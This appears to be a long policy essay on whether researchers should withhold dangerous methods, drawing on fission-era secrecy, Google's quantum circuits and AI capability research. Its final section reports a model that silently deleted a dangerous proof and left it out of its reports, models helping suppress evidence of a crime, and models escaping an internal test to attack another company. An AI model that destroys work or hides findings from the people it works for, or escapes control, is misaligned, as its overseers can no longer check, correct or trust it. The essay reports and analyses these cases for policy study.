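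Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the same comparison in a mathematical model of whether a developer should let anyone download an AI model. Commey replaces the fixed dates with random ones. Each group has a constant rate λ of obtaining a substitute by other means, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is

e^(−λt).

This is also how much an immediate release would add to the group's chance of having the capability by then. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release would have added 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance and 50 to the defenders'. With these rates, withholding delays the defenders more. But Commey's model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever get a substitute, so release would give them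 nearly the full benefit.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start before public release. This works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the release date. If the defenders' rate of finishing is μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose the selected defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and attackers have the baseline rate of 0.95. A head start of six months then works 52 per cent of the time, and one of a year works 64 per cent of the time. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance would be only 68 per cent, because attackers sometimes get there first. Extending the head start beyond a year therefore adds at most four percentage points.

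In Commey's model, each of the four policies compared was best for some combination of inputs, and how often each was best depended heavily on the range of values Commey allowed. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a group should estimate than for choosing a policy. It assumes that each group's rate stays constant and that groups search independently of one another. An announcement that sends a hundred people looking for the same answer, as Google's did, violates both assumptions.

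### Where the calculation fails

The calculation depends on there being a month when defences are ready. For a general capability, such as a model that reasons better, there may be nothing to patch and so no such month. Publishing only the result would still delay attackers from month 2 to month 8, but unless somebody uses those six months to prepare, the same harm happens later. The American physicists of 1940 had no defence to build either, and used their time to develop the bomb before Germany. OpenAI used part of GPT-2's staged release to study detection.

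Some attackers cannot use a method even when they have it. Google's circuits are useless without a large quantum computer, so publishing them would not enable any attack today. But better circuits reduce the size of the machine an attacker needs, which could make attacks possible sooner.

Defences also become ready at different times. Banks may replace their cryptography within a few years, but nobody can move early bitcoin whose owners have lost their keys, so those coins stay exposed permanently. A single total also doesn't distinguish between attackers, although four months in which thousands of criminals can act might do more harm than a year in which one intelligence service can.

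The inputs are also guesses, and a plausible change in one of them reversed the ranking. In the bird flu dispute, neither side could estimate how likely misuse was, let alone how many months it would take. A group doing this calculation should therefore try several values for each input. If one option ranks first for nearly all of them, the group has a fairly good reason to choose it.

### Whether rivals will find the method anyway

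In 1939 Joliot objected that a pact to withhold results was useless unless it covered every laboratory that might work on the question. Gokaslan and Cohen made a similar point about GPT-2 by building a copy. The cases mostly support their argument where several groups are already working on the problem.

The evidence is especially good for Google's circuits because others besides Schrottenloher were close. By 2 April 2026 Marcel Tiepelt had called the figures "not so surprising" in a NIST mailing list discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026). He thought Google had probably used optimisations similar to ones already described elsewhere. In July a group with Chinese state funding published its own design in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026). Long and colleagues add that the best score in the open contest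 kept falling after July, to about 58 per cent below Google's, although the two scores are not strictly comparable. Another entry needed only 813 qubits.

But the argument doesn't account for which rivals will find the method, or when. In the example above, rediscovery was certain, and withholding the method still cut exposure from ten months to four. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. A state may employ people who can do the research themselves, but many others cannot. Small groups, for example, reproduced o1's basic effect only after DeepSeek had published its method.

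Rediscovering an idea is also different from being able to use it. According to Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), the University of Pennsylvania physicists who worked out the science behind the Smyth Report meant their manuscript as a statement that scientific secrecy was futile. But they did not have to build a bomb, which took Soviet engineers four years.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and argue that researchers should ignore the chance that another group will publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is meant to prevent roughly what happened in 1939, when laboratories published because they expected others to, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

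The rule is hard for one laboratory to follow alone. If others publish, the silent laboratory loses the credit and protects nothing, as Columbia would have done once Paris had published. The rule seems most useful when an institution can apply the decision to everyone, as Breit's committee could in 1940 because it worked through the journals. Without such an institution, a group has to consider whether others will publish anyway.

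### Whether the result is most of the secret

Wiener thought the only atomic secret that might have been worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. If the same is true of other dangerous research, publishing a result without its method gives rivals nearly everything they need, and withholding the method hinders only honest colleagues.

How much a result reveals seems to depend on what was in doubt and on who learns of it. Hiroshima convinced Stalin, who controlled the money, that an atomic bomb would work, but his engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mainly helped large laboratories that could nearly do the work already. A would-be attacker could learn from the bird flu result that a transmissible virus was possible, but not which mutations would produce it.

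In Google's case, announcing the result may have helped rivals in a different way, probably by persuading capable people to spend time on this problem instead of another. Specialists already believed that better circuits were possible, and Tiepelt was not surprised by the figures. But nobody had published a comparable circuit in the four months after Google printed the main idea. Gidney remarked that the main difficulty is often realising that a problem is worth working on. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement was probably more of an attention hazard than an idea hazard.

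The claim therefore holds best when the method is a short idea that a specialist can recover by thinking or computing, and worst when it is a long series of practical steps. A group that believes its result gives nearly everything away has little to gain by withholding only the method. It should usually publish both the result and the method or, if it can tell defenders privately, neither. Anthropic and OpenAI may have reasoned like this when they withheld the names of the algorithms, although they have not explained that decision.

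### Whether secrecy protects mistakes

Open publication lets outsiders find errors in a result, as two recent papers on the same problem show. The Chinese-funded group published its design in full. The acknowledgements of its paper, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, thank one outsider for finding an error in a proof and another for noticing an inconsistency in the estimated number of gates. The group corrected both. Nobody outside Google's team could check its circuits in this way.

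Outsiders could still check the program behind Google's proof, and Trail of Bits found bugs in it. In the botulinum case, other laboratories went a long time without the sequence or the bacteria, so they were slow to find the mistake.

Errors can survive for reasons other than secrecy. Fermi's colleagues could read his measurement of carbon, yet two years passed before anyone corrected it. A small group of critics can catch many mistakes if they have the data, the time and some reason to doubt the result. Navaie proposes this approach for AI safety research. Researchers would share model parameters, prompts or test records with vetted people, who would try to replicate the work.

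Informing a private circle does little to correct the public's mistakes about a finding, which are a separate problem. The officials who know about the December 2026 weaknesses may understand them perfectly, but that did not help the people who sold bitcoin or expected the banks to fail.

### Whether withholding damages careers

Scientists who withhold a method can lose credit to someone else, as Kowarski did, although the delay did not cost Seaborg a Nobel Prize.

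With partial disclosure, researchers lose less by withholding their methods because they still get credit for the result. Google's team was widely recognised for its estimate, and when Schrottenloher matched it, Gidney publicly congratulated him on being the first to do so. Researchers can also prove they had the work by a certain date without revealing it, through a journal's date of receipt, a sealed packet or a published hash. Navaie's disclosure ladder includes a level with a similar effect, in which researchers register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

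These arrangements protect a researcher's priority better than their livelihood. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and an employer choosing between two candidates may give little weight to a hash. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, but none of the later groups seems to have tried this.

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, draw a different conclusion from the same incentives. They argue that because scientists advance by publishing and publishers profit from it, a system that relies on their judgement will sometimes release papers it should not. Withholding a paper can hurt a researcher's career, which is a reason to compensate people who withhold, but also a reason to doubt researchers who say their own paper is safe.

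### Whether discoverers should judge alone

Evans and colleagues add that scientists usually lack the expertise to assess a security risk, and may not have access to relevant classified information. They cite a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. The US biosecurity board unanimously supported publication, but Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. The board's advice on the bird flu papers was not binding either, so the final decision was up to the authors and editors.

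Leaving each group to decide for itself also favours publication, even if every group is careful. Suppose five groups have the same finding and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it secret. The chance that all five do so is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The least worried group will probably release the finding, as happened with GPT-2.

Giving several people a veto causes the opposite problem. If each of five reviewers independently has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless passage, the chance that at least one objects is about 67 per cent. The Microsoft team had this problem when the most cautious of its advisers had too much influence on what it cut. Holding a vote or naming one person to decide avoids both problems.

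Evans and colleagues think a government could be justified in restricting publication in extreme cases, for example if a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. However, they note that repressive governments routinely defend censorship by calling speech dangerous, so they think an agency should not act on its own estimate of costs and benefits without oversight and accountability. Bostrom is also torn. He thinks scholars are probably biased in favour of their own fields and that outsiders should take part in these decisions, but he also quotes the view that people who hold secrets gain status and power from them.

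Voluntary restraint avoids the danger of state censorship. Boyd proposed that citizens enforce it by publicly disapproving of people who spread sensitive information recklessly. The Federation of American Scientists replied that anyone likely to respond to such an appeal had probably already adopted restraint. Disapproval is least effective against people who sincerely believe publishing is right, such as Gokaslan and Cohen.

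The cases support seeking outside judgement, but not from any single kind of outsider. McMillan and Abelson published the discovery of neptunium without noticing its military use, which a specialist on Breit's committee would have seen. The bird flu board had independent experts but could not carry out its own recommendation. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government, which has security expertise but also includes the NSA, which can benefit from an unrepaired weakness. A group would do better to consult people with conflicting interests, including someone who needs the method for defence, and to publish the reasons for its decision.

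### Questions for a research group

Navaie suggests matching the effort spent on review to the stakes, with light requirements for exploratory work and the full procedure only for claims that will guide decisions about deployment or regulation. A group that has found something seriously dangerous should be able to answer the following questions before it announces anything.

1. Who could use the method but could not discover it? Withholding the method protects mainly against these people. If nobody fits the description, it achieves little.
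2. How soon could others rediscover it once they know the result? The group should search its own earlier papers for the main idea, as Schrottenloher did with Google's. It can also ask a trusted specialist, who has not seen the method, to guess it from the draft announcement.
3. What can defenders do with the result alone? The answer should come from people who would have to do the work, and should include how many months they would need with the method and without it.
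4. Can the group warn defenders first? It needs a list of recipients, a secure way to reach them and a plan for a leak.
5. If some people need the method, who will decide on access, under what law and with whose money? The bird flu board recommended managed access before anyone had settled this, and its plan collapsed.
6. How will outsiders check the claim? The options include a proof, a test on examples that outsiders choose, and inspection by an independent group that may publish its conclusions.
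7. How many people have already seen the method? Editors, reviewers and officials may have copies, and each one makes the secret less likely to last.
8. Who besides the discoverers will take part in the decision, and what does each of them stand to gain from publication or secrecy?
9. Who will lose credit or work by waiting, and how will the group compensate them?
10. What will anyone do with the lead time? If the group cannot name a person or organisation that will use it, the delay is probably not worth its cost.
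11. When does the secret expire?

Groups have often left open when they would publish what they withheld, as Szilard and his friends did in 1939 and Google did in 2026. Babbush and colleagues themselves note that leading computer security teams, including Google's own Project Zero, set strict deadlines for publishing the flaws they find. Others have tied publication to an event. The botulinum researchers chose the arrival of an antitoxin, and the physicists of 1940 chose the end of the war.

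Tying a method's release to an event reflects the danger better than tying it to a date, but the event may never happen. Some old bitcoin, for example, will always be vulnerable. A group could combine the two by releasing the method when defenders are ready, when someone else publishes it, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If the group wants to postpone that date, it should have to persuade someone outside the group and give its reasons in public.

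## How far the fission precedent applies to AI research

A research group that can answer all of these questions about its own finding can still face the problem of 1939, that silence works only if other groups keep it too. People who hope AI researchers will solve that problem sometimes point to the physicists. They argue that a small community of experts saw a danger before governments did, failed to agree on silence in 1939, but managed it in 1940, without any law and in time to make a difference. They argue that AI researchers, also a small community that has seen a danger early, could do the same for capability research, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from safety research.

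### Who makes the comparison, and who objects

Katja Grace checked the history behind this argument for MIRI, a research institute that wanted to know whether Szilard's story held lessons for advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that Szilard had made several important predictions correctly, but that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. She thought his campaign against publication was more successful and probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average over the ways events might have gone). But she added that this may not have mattered much, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The evidence about German graphite supports her caution about whether the physicists' restraint was useful.

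*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the broader lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and a responsibility to match. Alex Wellerstein's account suggests that their influence was smaller. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace that the push to build a bomb came from British scientists in 1941, and he doubted that Einstein and Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt changed the timing at all. He thought Szilard's most important contribution was his campaign for self-censorship, because it made physicists think concretely about secrecy and led to lasting institutions.

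Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are not thinking of self-censorship. Gibbons (2026) collects examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024, a US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first, and the next year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want more regulation look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead.

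Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and criticises what they imply about command, safety and a Manhattan Project for AI. She accepts that they are useful in one respect, because they draw attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, through the people who misuse it. She quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

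She mainly criticizes the weapons and the race to build them, so her criticism doesn't refute the argument from 1940. But it does expose a gap in that argument. A physicist who withheld a paper had nothing to sell, whereas an AI company can keep its method secret and still sell the resulting model to millions of people.

### How many groups could do the work

At least three laboratories could measure the neutrons from fission in 1939. A larger but still fairly small number of organisations are near the frontier of AI. Several are American, and the Chinese ones are close behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders.

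This part of the analogy holds better for companies than for people. In 1940 Gregory Breit could consult his whole uranium subcommittee by post, and he knew many of the authors whose papers he held. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. It is harder to keep a secret when hundreds of people need it for their daily work than when a few professors share it.

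### Whether scarce materials limit those who know how

An essay from the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, describes a hypothetical 1920s in which physicists discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone who understands the principles can build from Model T engine parts. Secrecy would then be almost the only protection, whereas in reality a country that had read every withheld fission paper still needed uranium ore and enormous industrial plants.

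AI falls somewhere between the two. Training a leading model takes a very large data centre, which few companies can afford. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that anyone can rent by the hour, and a better method reduces the number a developer needs. Suppose training a certain model takes 100,000 chips for three months, and five groups have that many. If somebody publishes a method that cuts the requirement tenfold, every group with 10,000 chips can train the model, and there may be fifty of those. There is a physical minimum to the amount of uranium that will explode, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing needed to train a model.

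Methods that save computing power are a better candidate for withholding than most other capability research, because a shortage of computing power keeps other people out and publishing the methods removes that barrier. The closest nuclear parallel is probably private centrifuge research, which the US government had four companies stop in the 1960s because centrifuges could make enrichment easier. By contrast, the papers of 1940 mostly showed physicists which route to take, and that route remained expensive.

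### Ideas, code and trained weights

Vannevar Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that sharing science with the Soviet Union would not give away the secret of the bomb. He wrote that it lay mainly "in the details of construction of the bombs themselves" and in the manufacturing processes. He also warned that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without keeping them from most American scientists too.

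Some AI secrets, such as the code that keeps thousands of chips working together or the long process of preparing training data, resemble Bush's manufacturing details. Others are ideas that an employee can remember and explain in a short conversation, such as rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

Trained weights, the parameters of a finished AI model, have no good nuclear counterpart. They are expensive to produce, yet a thief can copy them. If a spy had stolen the plans for the Hanford plutonium plant, the Soviet Union would still have had to build the plant. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, far fewer than the developer used to train it. A committee that reviews papers can't prevent such a theft, so an AI company that censors its publications perfectly may still lose its most valuable secret through poor security.

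### War and the shared enemy

By June 1940 the war had given American physicists an obvious reason to stay silent, but it also gave them a reason to build the bomb themselves. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, compares their reasons with those of AI developers. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government in 1940 that a bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and so might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they thought Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, began taking sleeping pills after concluding in 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb.

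Tallarita finds that AI developers today make the same two arguments, that the technology is inevitable and that an enemy will build it if they don't. For many Americans the enemy is China. That view might persuade American companies to keep their methods from Chinese ones, but an agreement that left out China would not bind DeepSeek, which could publish whatever it found. German physicists were also outside the 1940 arrangement, but they had already stopped publishing for their own reasons.

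The physicists also never stopped their own work. They kept results from Germany, and many then joined the project to build the bomb. Another essay in Common Dreams argues that fear of a German bomb kept them working after that threat had largely subsided. Their example is reasonable support for keeping a method from an adversary but poor support for slowing a technology down.

### From journals to company releases

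Breit could stop a paper because physicists relied on journals to publish their work. AI researchers can post a paper online without an editor's approval, so no journal could have prevented DeepSeek from publishing R1's training method.

Companies now review their own employees' papers, and governments have started to intervene when a company releases a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, reportedly over cybersecurity concerns. Controlling a release lets a government decide who uses the product and when, but not what the company publishes about its methods or how it uses the model internally.

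### Rivalry and staff who change companies

Under Szilard's plan, laboratories would stop publishing and send their manuscripts to one another. Commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to keep their training methods unpublished. But it also makes private exchange very hard, because a company that sent its methods to competitors, so that they could check them or prepare for the risks, would give away its advantage.

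Rivalry also limits what one cautious company can achieve. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model in April 2026, but it could not keep similar capabilities off the market by itself. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, and that OpenAI was offering a version to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

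Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, describes Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI in 2026 and then trained models at Anthropic. He resigned that September, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still applies, but it is hard to prove that somebody remembered an idea. Physicists moved too, but when Halban and Kowarski took their knowledge of reactors to England in 1940, they were taking it to an ally.

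Employees who move between companies could also help an agreement work. Someone who has worked at two of them can tell whether both are keeping to it, and Coxon's resignation shows that some employees will criticise their employers in public.

### What a committee for AI would need

Breit's committee needed little more than a mailing list, cooperative editors and a promise to publish eventually. A similar committee for AI would first have to decide which research to cover. Breit's subcommittee dealt with uranium, and its members could usually recognise a paper that might help make a bomb. Research on AI capabilities is much broader. A better way to train models to reason may help doctors, mathematicians and hackers, so a committee that held back everything with a dangerous use would hold back most of the field. It could start with a narrower category, such as methods that greatly reduce the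 computing needed to train a model, or that let AI systems improve their successors with little human help.

Everyone on Breit's subcommittee worked in the United States, but an AI committee would also need members from China and perhaps from any other country whose companies might publish the same methods. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. That order would suit safety rules, which a country can apply to its own companies, better than secrecy, since one foreign laboratory was enough to end the pact in 1939.

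Some of the people who would have to take part in international work support it. The open letter with more than 1,000 signatures asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *DW11's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (DW11, 2026), the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a few of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. The letter therefore has the senior names that the 1939 cable to Paris lacked, but none of the signatories could commit a company alone. Researchers are also not united. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes another open letter from about the same time on the importance of open-weight models.

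Credit is the easiest part to arrange, because a published hash or a register like the one Navaie proposed could protect a researcher's priority. Company researchers have salaries and often shares, so many of them can probably wait longer to publish than Herbert Anderson could when Szilard asked him to hold back his doctoral thesis in 1940. Students and academics would still need compensation.

Competition law was not an obstacle for the physicists, because their universities did not sell reactors. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies that agreed not to use a technique could face a similar accusation, even if they had good reasons. They can ask the department in advance whether it would object, and Congress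 could write an exemption. An outside panel that only advised on whether a paper was dangerous would probably run less legal risk than companies that met to set common limits on their products. Cryptographers already have such a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which could be a model for one in AI.

How easily members of an agreement could detect cheating depends on what they had promised. Everyone would see if a company published a method it had agreed to withhold. Physicists in Britain noticed the neptunium letter of June 1940 and protested. But a company that had agreed not to use a method could use it inside its own data centre without outsiders knowing. To detect that, inspectors would need access to each company's training runs and records.

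Companies have allowed outsiders some access of this kind, as Anthropic did for METR, but some have allowed more than others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. An agreement covering the use of methods would require the same access to every member, including the Chinese ones, and all the arrangements described here fall far short of that.

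A committee might also outlast its purpose. Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy about fission began with individuals, then passed to the journals, to civilian officials and, by 1943, to the army. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. The NSA has reportedly asked to see significant AI-assisted code-breaking discoveries first, so in cryptography control may already be moving from researchers to officials. Researchers who set up a committee for AI should probably set a date for it to close unless its members vote to renew it.

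### When an AI model makes the discovery

Szilard could argue with Fermi about whether to publish because both of them knew what they had found. An AI system working alone may now find something dangerous before any person does, and people may learn of it only from the system's report. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what four models would do in that position: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

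The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a finding that no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They mentioned that these reports often leaked to the military, but never called a finding dangerous or referred to weapons. In one version of the prompt, they said only that the model had proved "polynomial factoring", a fast way to break large numbers into their factors, and had verified it on numbers of 4,096 binary digits. The model had to realise for itself that this would break much of today's encryption.

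Each prompt also contained two or three other findings from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). Within a field, the experimenters kept these the same and changed only the main finding. They chose it from eight, five of which were dual-use. If a model treated two main findings differently, the difference was therefore probably due to the findings themselves.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the runs it also deleted the result. In one of them it erased the only copy of the factoring proof, then described just the ordinary findings. In another report, however, it warned that the factoring result compromised RSA and recommended treating it as the highest priority. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 rarely deleted a finding, and they always reported the deletion when they did.

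Other people could have overruled Szilard when he held back his reactor paper, because the Physical Review had a copy and his colleagues knew about it. But GPT-5.6 deleted a proof without mentioning it, so nobody could overrule it, check whether the proof was right or warn the people who depended on the encryption. Its silence did avoid signalling to others that the result was feasible. A model that reports having deleted something is more honest with its employer, but if the report leaks, readers learn that there was something worth deleting.

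Deletion may not keep the secret for long, because other copies of the same model, working for other customers, might find the same proof, and so might a rival company's model. If only AI systems can make such discoveries, the companies that control the strongest models have more power to prevent rediscovery than any physicist had in 1940, at least until open-weight models catch up.

The experiment is good evidence that a current model can recognise a dangerous finding without a hint, and that it will sometimes hide the finding from the people it works for. The comparison between the four models is also useful because they all faced the same situation. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would hide 93 per cent of dangerous findings in real laboratories. The prompt raised the possibility of a military leak and gave the model no way to consult a person privately, so leaving the finding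 out may have looked like the only responsible choice.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Souly and colleagues separately examined how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The other three models' better record is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked 16 models to help a company suppress evidence of a crime. Most helped, but four consistently behaved well. The researchers could not tell whether those four were better aligned, had trained on similar examples or had recognised the test.

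A better experiment would give the model a private channel to a named person and test whether the model used it. Companies could do the same by instructing research agents to report dangerous findings to such a person, leave them out of ordinary reports and delete nothing. They would still have to secure the agents. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and that OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried it out after escaping an internal test. A model that can do that could also take a withheld method out of the company without anyone deciding to release it.
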